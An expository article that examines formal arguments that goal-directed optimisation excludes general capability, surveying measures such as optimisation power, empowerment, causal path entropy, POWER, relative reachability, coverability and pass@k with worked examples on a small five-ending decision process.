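# Formal arguments that goal-directed optimisation excludes general capability

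## The claim and the ideas it depends on

In artificial intelligence, *optimisation* is any process that makes high-scoring outcomes more likely. The rule that gives the scores is the *objective*. *Generality* is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks or goals. Some writers argue that a system that optimises towards an objective cannot be generally capable, however well it does at that objective. Several support this claim with definitions and proofs.

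1. Optimisation concentrates outcomes. A system that optimises well brings about a small set of high-scoring outcomes and avoids the rest.
2. Concentration removes options. As the outcomes narrow, the system loses the means of reaching others.
3. Generality needs options. A system that is to do well at many different goals must be able to reach many different outcomes.

If all three hold, more optimisation means less generality, and a complete optimiser has no generality at all.

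Some versions of the argument skip steps. Myshko (2026), in *The Ontological Death of Optimization*, holds that good performance can never establish intelligence, and defines intelligence as "the continuous impossibility of final stabilization". Other writers place the limit in a system's concepts. According to *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a system with a fixed language for describing the world can keep improving its predictions without ever becoming able to build a new language when the old one is inadequate. On that view, open-ended intelligence cannot consist of optimisation within a fixed representation.

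### Objectives, rewards and policies

Most of the proofs use a model of choice called a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. In a commuter's journey home, for example, the states are the office, the station, the bus stop and home. The actions are walking to the station, walking to the bus stop and boarding. Suppose the train gets the commuter home in 20 minutes nine times out of ten and in 60 minutes otherwise, while the bus always takes 30. The reward is minus one for each minute of travel. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the commuter got there.

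A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "from the office, go to the station; at the station, board". The best policy depends on the objective, even when the roads and timetable stay the same. The train policy is better if the objective is the highest average total reward, because its journeys average 24 minutes against 30 for the bus, but the bus policy is better if the objective is never to travel for more than 40 minutes. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input, so the same rule can get the commuter home on Monday and to the cinema on Tuesday.

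The example also separates two ideas that the argument connects. A commuter who goes straight home every evening has a narrow *outcome spread*, meaning that the outcomes actually produced vary little. The commuter's *achievable range*, the set of outcomes they could bring about if each were the goal, may still include the cinema and a friend's flat. The middle step of the argument treats a narrow spread as a cause of a narrow range. It sometimes is, as when a commuter sells the car because the train is good enough and can then no longer reach places without a station. Stating this step mathematically requires an option measure, a number for how many futures remain available from a state, or how much value can be obtained from it under varied goals.

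### Two formal accounts of optimisation

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) describes optimisation in mathematics as finding the best available object with respect to an objective function. That is enough for someone who has a function and wants its maximum, but less useful to someone who looks at a system or its results and wants to know how much optimisation has taken place. Two answers to this question come up most often in the debate.

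Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a number. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with a preference ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. For a finite set, counting will do. The optimisation power behind an outcome is then:

$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as this one}}$$

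The unit of optimisation is the bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or one in four, are at least that good, and the base-2 logarithm of four is two, so the result represents 2 bits. The best outcome would represent 3 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so 20 bits correspond to a fraction of about one in a million.

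Counting treats every outcome as equally likely in the absence of optimisation, which is rarely true. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore use a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if the agent takes some standard action. If the top two outcomes together have a 50% chance by default, achieving the second best is worth 1 bit rather than 2.

The number shows how high in the ranking a system's results tend to fall, but two systems with the same number may differ greatly in how varied their results are. An action that always gives the second best of the eight outcomes scores 2 bits. So does an action that gives the best outcome half the time (3 bits) and the fourth best the other half (1 bit), because an action's score is the average over its outcomes. Yudkowsky (2008) observes in *Optimization* that someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's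 chess computer, will find it much easier to predict that the machine will win than to predict the final position. There are an enormous number of winning positions, even though they are only a part of all possible positions.

The other account is based on how a system moves rather than on how unlikely its final state is. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. One of its examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the value of (x² − 2)². If a programmer overwrites the guess halfway through, the next adjustments start moving it back towards the root. Similarly, if an intruder takes down a wall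 at night, a team of builders with a blueprint will put it up again. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimising system, because shifting one ball slightly makes them all come to rest somewhere else.

Flint grades such systems on several scales, one of which, *retargetability*, is closely related to options. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory registers will make a robot that moves a vase to one spot move it to another, but no comparable change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree lies somewhere between, since growing leaves of a new shape would require the same genetic edit in all of its cells at once.

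Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, groups Yudkowsky's and Flint's accounts under the intuition that optimisation pushes the world into a small set of states from any of many starting states. This is very nearly the first step of the argument. Anyone who adopts these definitions accepts some kind of concentration as part of what "optimisation" means, so for them the dispute is mostly about the two later steps.

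### Generality as success at goals

Generality needs a definition too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes as far as to say that without an explicit meaning for "general", claims that AI will reach generality are not even well-formed. The best-known mathematical candidate comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence by experts, drew out what they had in common, and arrived at a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

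$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Its terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. It is a policy in a broad sense, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the chances of each next action.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments whose chances a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
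- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The sum includes the agent's expected reward in every environment, with simpler environments given more weight. Each additional bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million.

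Each environment sets its own goal through the way it gives reward, so the formula has no separate term for the goal. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. With heavily biased coins, it may be better to guess none or two. An agent that keeps count and adapts will do well in both versions. In a narrow sense, its goal is fixed (get as much reward as possible), but how it must act to achieve that varies with the environment.

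Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it is excellent in one fairly complex environment and useless in almost all others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and conclude that the crude learner is more intelligent. The most general agent on this definition is AIXI, a theoretical perfect maximiser of reward. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

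Other definitions also rely on goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning that the agent must succeed in many domains without using excessive resources. Optimisation power in a single domain is not enough. In a discussion titled *Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI*, a participant counts humans as general intelligences because, given almost any goal, they can very often steer the future closer to it. This is close to saying that a general system has a good goal-conditioned policy for a very wide set of goals. Myshko's definition has a quite different basis, since a system that meets every goal anyone sets it could still fail to satisfy the definition by settling into a final state.

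### Three subjects of the claim

The claim that optimisation excludes generality may be about a system shaped by training, a system that itself pursues goals, or the state of the world after the system has acted. A proof about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Something produced by optimisation need not be an optimiser itself. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls the Toyota Corolla an optimised object because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms would make a car, though it is not optimal, since better cars are possible. The designers did the optimising, and the car has no goal. Similarly, training adjusts the internal numbers of a face-recognition network so that it scores well on an objective, but once in use the network only turns an image into an answer. Flint classes such a network as an AI system that is not an optimising system.

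A trained model may not satisfy the objective it was trained on. The common belief that it does is called the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025). The paper argues that this assumption fails under realistic conditions because of errors of approximation (the model cannot represent the ideal solution), estimation (the data are limited) and optimisation (training does not find the best available fit). Applying a theorem about perfect maximisers to a trained model therefore requires a further argument.

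Researchers have tried to measure directly, from a system's behaviour, whether it pursues goals of its own. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness, which they can compute for a Markov decision process. It applies to one known utility function (a numerical score for how much an agent values each outcome) or to a class of candidates, so an investigator does not have to know the goal beforehand. A separate measure is useful because a system can optimise without being a goal-directed agent. Flint counts a tree as an optimising system because it keeps growing towards its mature form after losing branches, but does not count it as a goal-directed agent, whereas a robot that carries a ball to a chosen place is both.

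Narrowing the possible states of the world does not necessarily narrow what the optimiser can do. When Flint's builders finish, the building site has gone from a great many possible arrangements of timber and brick to one particular house, but with another blueprint the builders could start on a different house the next week. Yudkowsky's bits describe the outcome, so we cannot infer from a high figure for the finished house what else the builders can do.

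### What an impossibility result establishes

An *impossibility result* is a proof that no system can satisfy all of a stated set of conditions. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen of these results in *Impossibility Results in AI* and sorted them by the mechanism that causes the impossibility.

| Category | What creates the obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal reasoning cannot settle every question that it can express | Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt |
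| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Behaviour alone does not separate a person's preferences from their way of planning |
| Induction | Limited experience fits too many possible rules | The no free lunch theorem, by which all learning methods perform equally when averaged uniformly over all problems |
| Trade-offs | Several desirable properties cannot all hold at once | Arrow's theorem on systems of voting |
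| Intractability | A solution would need too much time, memory or computing power | Shallow neural networks lose efficiency when they approximate deep ones |

The three-step argument has the form of a trade-off between optimisation and generality, though some of its supporters draw on induction or deduction instead. Brcic and Yampolskiy also separate results about formal mathematical models from results about systems that learn from observation, and they record whether each result has a proof. They list Arrow's theorem and the no free lunch theorems as proven, and Goodhart's law, the warning about treating a measure as a target, as unproven.

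Even a sound proof rules out only the combination of conditions it defines. Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss an argument that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence. The argument uses self-referential orders to rule out explicit control, in which a system takes every order literally. They point out that it would apply equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person's attempt at self-control. It does not rule out other forms of control, such as having the system interpret orders with common sense.

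Research on optimisation itself has produced a similar case. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) set out six formal conditions for a good utility-based measure of optimisation. For example, the measure should rise whenever expected utility rises, and rescaling the utility function should not change it. They proved that any measure meeting all six is expected utility on some chosen scale, which conflicts with their informal seventh requirement, that the measure should offer new insight. The conflict disappears if they drop the condition that the score for a probability distribution be the average of the scores for its outcomes. A proposal by Scott Garrabrant then meets the other five. It defines the amount of optimisation as the smallest change to the default probability distribution that would have produced a result at least as good.

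Assumptions about the systems themselves matter in the same way. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* argues against optimisation in a fixed representation, relying partly on an assumption that requires an unbounded source of novelty. Every physical system is finite, and the paper accepts that no individual system could be such a source. It concludes that either the assumption is false of real systems or the novelty has to come from outside the individual.

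## How options and coverage are measured

Researchers have proposed several option measures that could make the middle step of the argument precise. A small example shows how they differ. From a start state, an agent can move to ending A, ending B or a hub. From the hub, it can move to ending C, D or E. The agent cannot leave an ending or return from the hub to the start. Moves are deterministic unless stated otherwise.

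### Reachable states and empowerment

The simplest measure is the size of the reachable set, the number of different states that an agent could be in after n moves:

$$N_n(s) = \left|\{s' : \text{some sequence of } n \text{ actions can lead from } s \text{ to } s'\}\right|$$

With two moves, the count is five at the start, three at the hub and one at A.

This count includes outcomes that the agent cannot choose. Suppose the hub's three doors are faulty, and each sends the agent to C, D or E at random. The agent can still reach three endings, but its choice of door makes no difference.

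Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that excludes such cases. They treat the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register, and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel. The definition uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 when the result is certain and log₂ n when n results are equally likely. Empowerment in state r is then:

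$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A \mid r), \qquad I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is the later sensor reading. The mutual information I is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. At the hub with faulty doors, knowing the action does not help predict the ending, so empowerment is 0.

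*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits at the hub with working doors, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits at A. At the start it is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits over two moves.

Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures potential influence. The random choice of actions that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment, and the agent need not act that way. An agent that has gone from the hub to C every day for a year still has 1.58 bits of empowerment whenever it is at the hub.

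### Causal path entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, measured the variety of whole futures instead of end points. Their causal path entropy is:

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\; \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

X is the present state, and the integral covers every path x(t) that the system could follow from it up to the time horizon τ. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, puts the result in physical units. In the five-ending example the paths are discrete, so the integral becomes a sum. With base-2 logarithms and no constant, this sum gives the entropy of the future path in bits.

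The calculation needs a probability for each path. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose each available move. From the start, it then reaches A and B with probability 1/3 each and C, D and E with probability 1/9 each, so the start scores about 2.11 bits. The hub scores 1.58 bits and A scores 0.

Path entropy depends on how likely the agent is to take each path, so the same place can have different scores. If the agent at the hub goes to C 98% of the time and to D and E 1% each, the hub's path entropy drops to 0.16 bits, although the same three doors are open. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019), which applies causal entropy to a model of a poverty trap, notes that such a model has to make the agents' possible actions explicit.

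*Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes causal path entropy as a measure of the diversity of future options available to an agent. This is accurate only when the randomness represents the agent's own choices. Suppose the system includes a lottery with eight equally likely results that runs whenever the agent reaches A. A then has 3 bits of path entropy, more than the hub, but the agent at A still controls nothing, so its empowerment is still 0.

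Wissner-Gross and Freer used the measure to define a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures. They note that this force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found that the force is also zero if time runs in steps and the noise is the same in every state. Each step then adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system starts, so all states have equal path entropy. Kappen notes that a relative entropy, which compares the paths with a reference process, does vary with the starting state, but it depends on a function that the original paper leaves unspecified.

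### POWER and attainable utility

Neither empowerment nor path entropy involves a goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a reward, and calculate how well the best possible policy would do for that goal. Their measure, POWER, averages the results over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

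$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V*, the optimal value, is the highest expected total reward that any policy can obtain from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a γ near 1 describes a far-sighted agent. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front turns the total into an average over time. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

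Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at A can only take the reward there, which averages 1/2. An agent at the hub can choose the best of three rewards. The expected maximum of n such rewards is n/(n + 1), so the agent's POWER is 3/4. A far-sighted agent at the start can choose among five endings, so its POWER is 5/6.

The *attainable utility* of a single goal is the optimal value for that goal, so POWER is a rescaled average of attainable utilities. Averaging discards much of the information they contain. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem that optimal value functions encode the structure of a deterministic environment. A POWER of 3/4, however, could come from any environment with a choice among three equally accessible endings.

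### Losses compared with a baseline

Research on side effects uses attainable utility to measure how much an action has changed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room, for example, without listing every possible kind of damage in advance. They compare the present state s with a baseline state s′. For a set 𝓡 of reward functions, the attainable-utility difference is:

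$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \left|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\right|$$

Their own measure, *relative reachability*, looks at states instead of rewards. They first define the reachability of state y from state x, where N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

With no discount (γᵣ = 1), this is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the set 𝒮:

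$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\right)$$

The example has seven states, counting the start and the hub. With the start as the baseline and no discount, an agent at the hub has lost access to the start, A and B, so it scores 3/7. An agent at A has lost access to everything except A, so it scores 6/7. If attainable utility is measured over five goals, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a different ending, the hub scores 2/5 because two goals have become impossible, and A scores 4/5. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both the hub and A the maximum score of 1. Krakovna and colleagues reject this measure because it penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

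The two formulas also treat gains differently. With a discount of 0.9 per step, C has a reachability of 0.81 from the start and 0.9 from the hub. Relative reachability ignores this improvement, while the attainable-utility formula counts it as a change.

The score depends on the baseline as well as the formula. An agent that has gone through the hub to C scores 6/7 compared with the start, but only 3/7 compared with the state it would have been in had it waited at the hub, because A and B were already out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the second kind of baseline, which replaces only the agent's last action with inaction. A starting-state baseline can reward an agent for preventing changes it did not cause, such as a diner eating the sushi on a conveyor belt.

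The table gives the scores for three states, using two moves for the entropies and a far-sighted agent for POWER.

| Measure | Start | Hub | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable endings | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Causal path entropy with random moves (bits) | 2.11 | 1.58 | 0 |
| POWER with independent uniform rewards | 5/6 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Attainable-utility change from the start, five goals | 0 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
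| Relative reachability loss from the start | 0 | 3/7 | 6/7 |

### The entropy of visited states

A policy can leave most of its options unused. To describe what a policy actually does, researchers use its *occupancy measure*, the probability of being in each state at each step. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, write the occupancy of state x at step h under policy π as d. Its entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its visits:

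$$d^\pi_h(x) = \Pr{}^{\pi}[x_h = x], \qquad H(d^\pi_h) = -\sum_x d^\pi_h(x)\log_2 d^\pi_h(x)$$

After two moves, a policy that chooses actions at random has an outcome entropy of about 2.11 bits, and a policy that always goes to the same ending has 0. The random policy scores below the maximum because it reaches A and B too often. A policy that goes to the hub three times in five, and to A and B once in five each, reaches every ending equally often and scores the maximum of 2.32 bits. This distribution gives the start its empowerment.

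The score also depends on whether it counts only the final state or every state on the path. A policy that always goes through the hub to C has an outcome entropy of 0. Counting every state gives an entropy of 1.58 bits, because the policy spends one step each at the start, the hub and C. Anyone claiming that optimisation reduces the entropy of visited states should therefore specify which measure they mean.

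### Coverage in reinforcement learning theory

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards, "coverage" usually describes data. A learner that has only a fixed set of records can evaluate a policy reliably only if the records include the situations that the policy would lead to. Xie and colleagues measure this with the *concentrability* coefficient. For a data distribution μ and a class of policies Π, it is:

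$$C_{\text{conc}}(\mu) = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h}\; \left\|\frac{d^\pi_h}{\mu_h}\right\|_\infty$$

The coefficient compares how often a policy produces a pair of state and action at a given step with how often the data contain that pair. It is the largest such ratio over all policies, steps and pairs, so a low coefficient means good coverage. If the data come from an agent that moved at random, the move from the hub to C makes up 1/9 of the second-step records, while a policy that always goes to C makes that move every time. The coefficient is therefore 9. If the data come from an agent that always went to A, the coefficient is infinite, because some policies make moves that never appear in the records.

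*Coverability* is the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \inf_{\mu}\, C_{\text{conc}}(\mu)$$

In the example, coverability is 5, which requires data containing all five final moves equally often. Xie and colleagues proved that an agent can explore efficiently when coverability is low, even without knowing the ideal data distribution, if its class of value estimates meets a technical condition called completeness.

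An environment in which policies can reach many distinct outcomes has high coverability, which theorists regard as a difficulty. Removing endings B to E would lower coverability from 5 to 1, the best possible value, and reduce empowerment at the start to 0.

Coverability also depends on which policies are considered, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit. If the class contains only the policy that goes to A, the coefficient is 1 even with all five endings available. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?* (2023) describes a weaker requirement that the data match only the best policy. If A is the best ending, records of an agent that always went to A meet this requirement perfectly, but they are useless when the data must match all policies.

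Another choice is whether to cover states or whole trajectories. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes learning algorithms on this basis. If an agent steps into a left or a right room 20 times in a row, there are only two states to cover at each step but more than a million different trajectories.

### Coverage in language models and pass@k

For language models, coverage usually means whether repeated attempts will include a good answer. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

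$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the task is to reach C. The random policy succeeds with probability 1/9, so its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@10 is 69%. A policy that always goes to A never succeeds, however many attempts it makes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect pass@k with the probabilities that a model gives to good answers. Their coverage profile compares a model π̂ with a reference distribution π over responses y to prompts x:

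$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\,\hat\pi(y\mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{N}\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

This is the proportion of the reference's responses that the model produces at most 1/N times as often as the reference does. Lower is again better. Chen and colleagues proved that sampling about N responses and keeping the best gives a shortfall in reward, compared with a reference policy for the task, of the same order as this proportion. The result assumes that a reward function can recognise a correct response. A high pass@k is of little practical use without a way to pick out the good attempt.

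Which model has better coverage depends on the reference. Suppose N is 2 and the reference reaches all five endings equally often. The random policy then has a perfect score of 0, since it reaches even C more than half as often as the reference does. The policy that always goes to A misses the other four endings and scores 0.8. If the reference instead always goes to A, that policy scores 0 and the random policy scores 1, because the random policy reaches A only a third as often as the reference does.

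### States, policies and whole systems

These measures describe different kinds of thing.

| Measure | What it describes | What someone must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable-set size, empowerment | A state | Time horizon; which details count |
| Causal path entropy | A state, given the chances of each path | Time horizon; those chances |
| POWER, attainable utility | A state | Goals; discount rate |
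| Relative reachability | A state compared with a baseline | Baseline; list of states |
| Entropy of visited states | A policy | Starting state; which steps count |
| Concentrability | A set of data | Class of policies |
| Coverability | An environment | Class of policies |
| Coverage profile | A model's responses | Reference distribution; N |
| Pass@k | A system on a set of tasks | Tasks; k |

Generality belongs to a whole system, because it concerns how the system's behaviour changes when its goal changes. POWER does not capture this, since it assumes perfect play for every goal. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version for agents with limited knowledge. It uses a function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy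 that the agent would actually follow:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D,\; a\sim \text{pol}(R,\gamma)(s),\; s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the goal, the agent's first action a and the state s′ that follows it under the transition probabilities T. Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with another environment that has five endings, two of which an agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the score in this environment depends on what the agent knows. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2, one that has learned the way to the three easy endings scores 3/4, and one that knows every route scores 5/6.

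The next table applies this to three systems at the start of the example. One moves at random, one always goes to A, and one has a goal-conditioned policy that goes to whichever ending is its goal. Each pass rate is an average over five tasks, one for each ending.

| System | Outcome entropy (bits) | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | POWER with the system's own policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 2.11 | 20% | 81% | 1/2 |
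| Always goes to A | 0 | 20% | 20% | 1/2 |
| Goes to the ending it is given | 0 for each goal | 100% | 100% | 5/6 |

All three systems start in a state with 2.32 bits of empowerment. Two of them have zero outcome entropy, and these are the least capable and the most capable of the three. The random mover has the widest spread of outcomes but cannot pursue any goal.

A proof could have three steps. First, a perfect optimiser always produces the same outcome, so its outcome entropy is 0. Second, zero entropy means that only one outcome is possible. Third, a system with only one possible outcome cannot be general. The first step is about a policy with one fixed goal. The second is about what is possible from a state, and five endings remain possible from the start whatever the agent's policy. The third is about how a system responds to many goals. The goal-conditioned system satisfies the first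 step for every goal it receives, and it also achieves every goal.

The same mistake can occur in a proof that compares a state before the agent acts with a state afterwards. An agent that goes to A loses all of its empowerment, from 2.32 bits to 0, but so does the random mover, wherever it ends up, because the endings are final. To attribute the loss to optimisation, a proof would have to show that optimising agents lose more than others do.

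The measure of optimisation power introduced earlier rises with the number of options. An agent that achieves the best of five equally likely endings has exerted log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, which equals the empowerment of the starting state. If only two equally likely endings were reachable, achieving the better one would count as 1 bit.

Some links between these quantities do have proofs. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a human who has one of N possible goals and a robot that does not know which. They measure the human's power by attainment:

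$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

In the simplest case, C is the probability that the human achieves goal g when pursuing it. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values favour goals that the human can achieve reliably. *Goal revelation* is the information that an observer gains about the goal G by watching the trajectory ξ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that:

$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi\mid s) \le I(A\to\xi\mid s) \le \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

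B is a lower bound that rises with the human's power. The remaining terms are, in order, goal revelation, the influence of the human's actual behaviour on the trajectory, and empowerment, here calculated for whole trajectories.

If each of the five endings has one goal and every goal is achieved perfectly, all four quantities equal 2.32 bits. This supports a precise version of the argument's third step, that generality needs options: nobody can reliably achieve five different goals from a state with less than 2.32 bits of empowerment. It does not support the second step, which needs a link from a narrow outcome under one goal to a loss of empowerment.

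The inequalities do not hold in reverse. Suppose the example is rewired so that an agent seeking A arrives at B, one seeking B arrives at C, and so on, with one seeking E arriving at A. An observer who knows the wiring can still identify every goal from the outcome, so goal revelation is still 2.32 bits, but the agent never reaches its goal. If the agent moves at random, empowerment is 2.32 bits and goal revelation is 0. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that their three scores were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

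### Horizon, description and goals

Even a proof that uses one measure throughout depends on how that measure is set up. In the example, the start leads to A, B or the hub in one move, so its empowerment over one move is 1.58 bits, the same as the hub's. Over two moves, the start's empowerment is 2.32 bits. Similarly, the start and the hub both have a POWER of 3/4 for an extremely short-sighted agent, because each offers a choice of three next states.

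Salge and colleagues show the same effect in a maze of 100 squares, where an agent can stay put or move in four directions. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. Over one step, an agent with no wall next to it scores the same in a small closed room as in an open field. Over a hundred steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all positions score the same. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which a state's empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it has no long-run value.

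Empowerment and POWER also depend on how the world is described, even when the world and the agent's abilities stay the same. Suppose that A is a room with ten hooks, and that an agent arriving there can hang its hat permanently on any one of them. Empowerment at A is 0 if the description records only the room, but log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, about twice as much as at the hub, if it also records which hook the agent used. Recording the hook also raises the POWER of A from 1/2 to 10/11, above the hub's 3/4, if each hook has an independent reward.

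Salge and colleagues report that an agent's empowerment depends on what its sensors register, using a grid world with a box that the agent can push. If the sensors register only the agent's own position, every square has the same empowerment. If they also register the box's position, squares near the box have higher empowerment, though the agent can do no more than before. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a matrix in the formula to select which parts of the state count.

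Details that the agent cannot control have less effect. If each ending appears on a screen as one of 1,000 random images, the number of reachable images is 5,000, but empowerment at the start is still 2.32 bits because the agent cannot choose which of an ending's images appears. Coverability also stays at 5. Xie and colleagues give the practical example of video games, where the number of possible screens is enormous but coverability depends only on the much smaller number of underlying game states.

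POWER depends on the goals as well, as the far-sighted scores below show.

| Distribution of goals | Start | Hub | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform reward at each ending | 5/6 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| One uniform reward shared by all endings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward of 1 at one ending, chosen at random | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Reward of 1 at A, always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The extra choices at the hub are worth nothing when all endings are equally good, and the state with no choices left is as good as the start when the goal is always A. The same issue arises with the hats and hooks. If no goal depends on where the hat hangs, the POWER of A returns to 1/2 while its empowerment stays at 3.32 bits. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence has its own weighting of goals, which favours simpler environments. A proof that measures lost options under one weighting and generality under another therefore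 needs a further step to show that a loss of options is also a loss of generality.

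## Direct proofs that optimisation narrows options, and where they fail

No published work appears to prove that optimisation and generality exclude each other, with both terms defined and every step shown. Several works argue for the claim informally or prove a closely related one.

### The nearest published arguments

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no agent can let one rigid goal determine all its decisions and still be flexible enough for a complex environment. Heylighen's example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It would have to judge every possible step by its effect on paperclip production, and the number of steps grows very rapidly. If it replaced the wood in its factory with metal to keep out termites, it would have to deal with rust, and if it then replaced the metal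 with concrete, it would have to deal with concrete rot.

Heylighen argues that living things avoid this explosion because their many separate preferences, such as hunger, fear and a dislike of bitter tastes, rule out most options before planning begins. Language models absorb similar preferences from human writing. Forcing a model to consider only one utility function would remove that filter and make the model less creative and less intelligent, even at achieving its objective.

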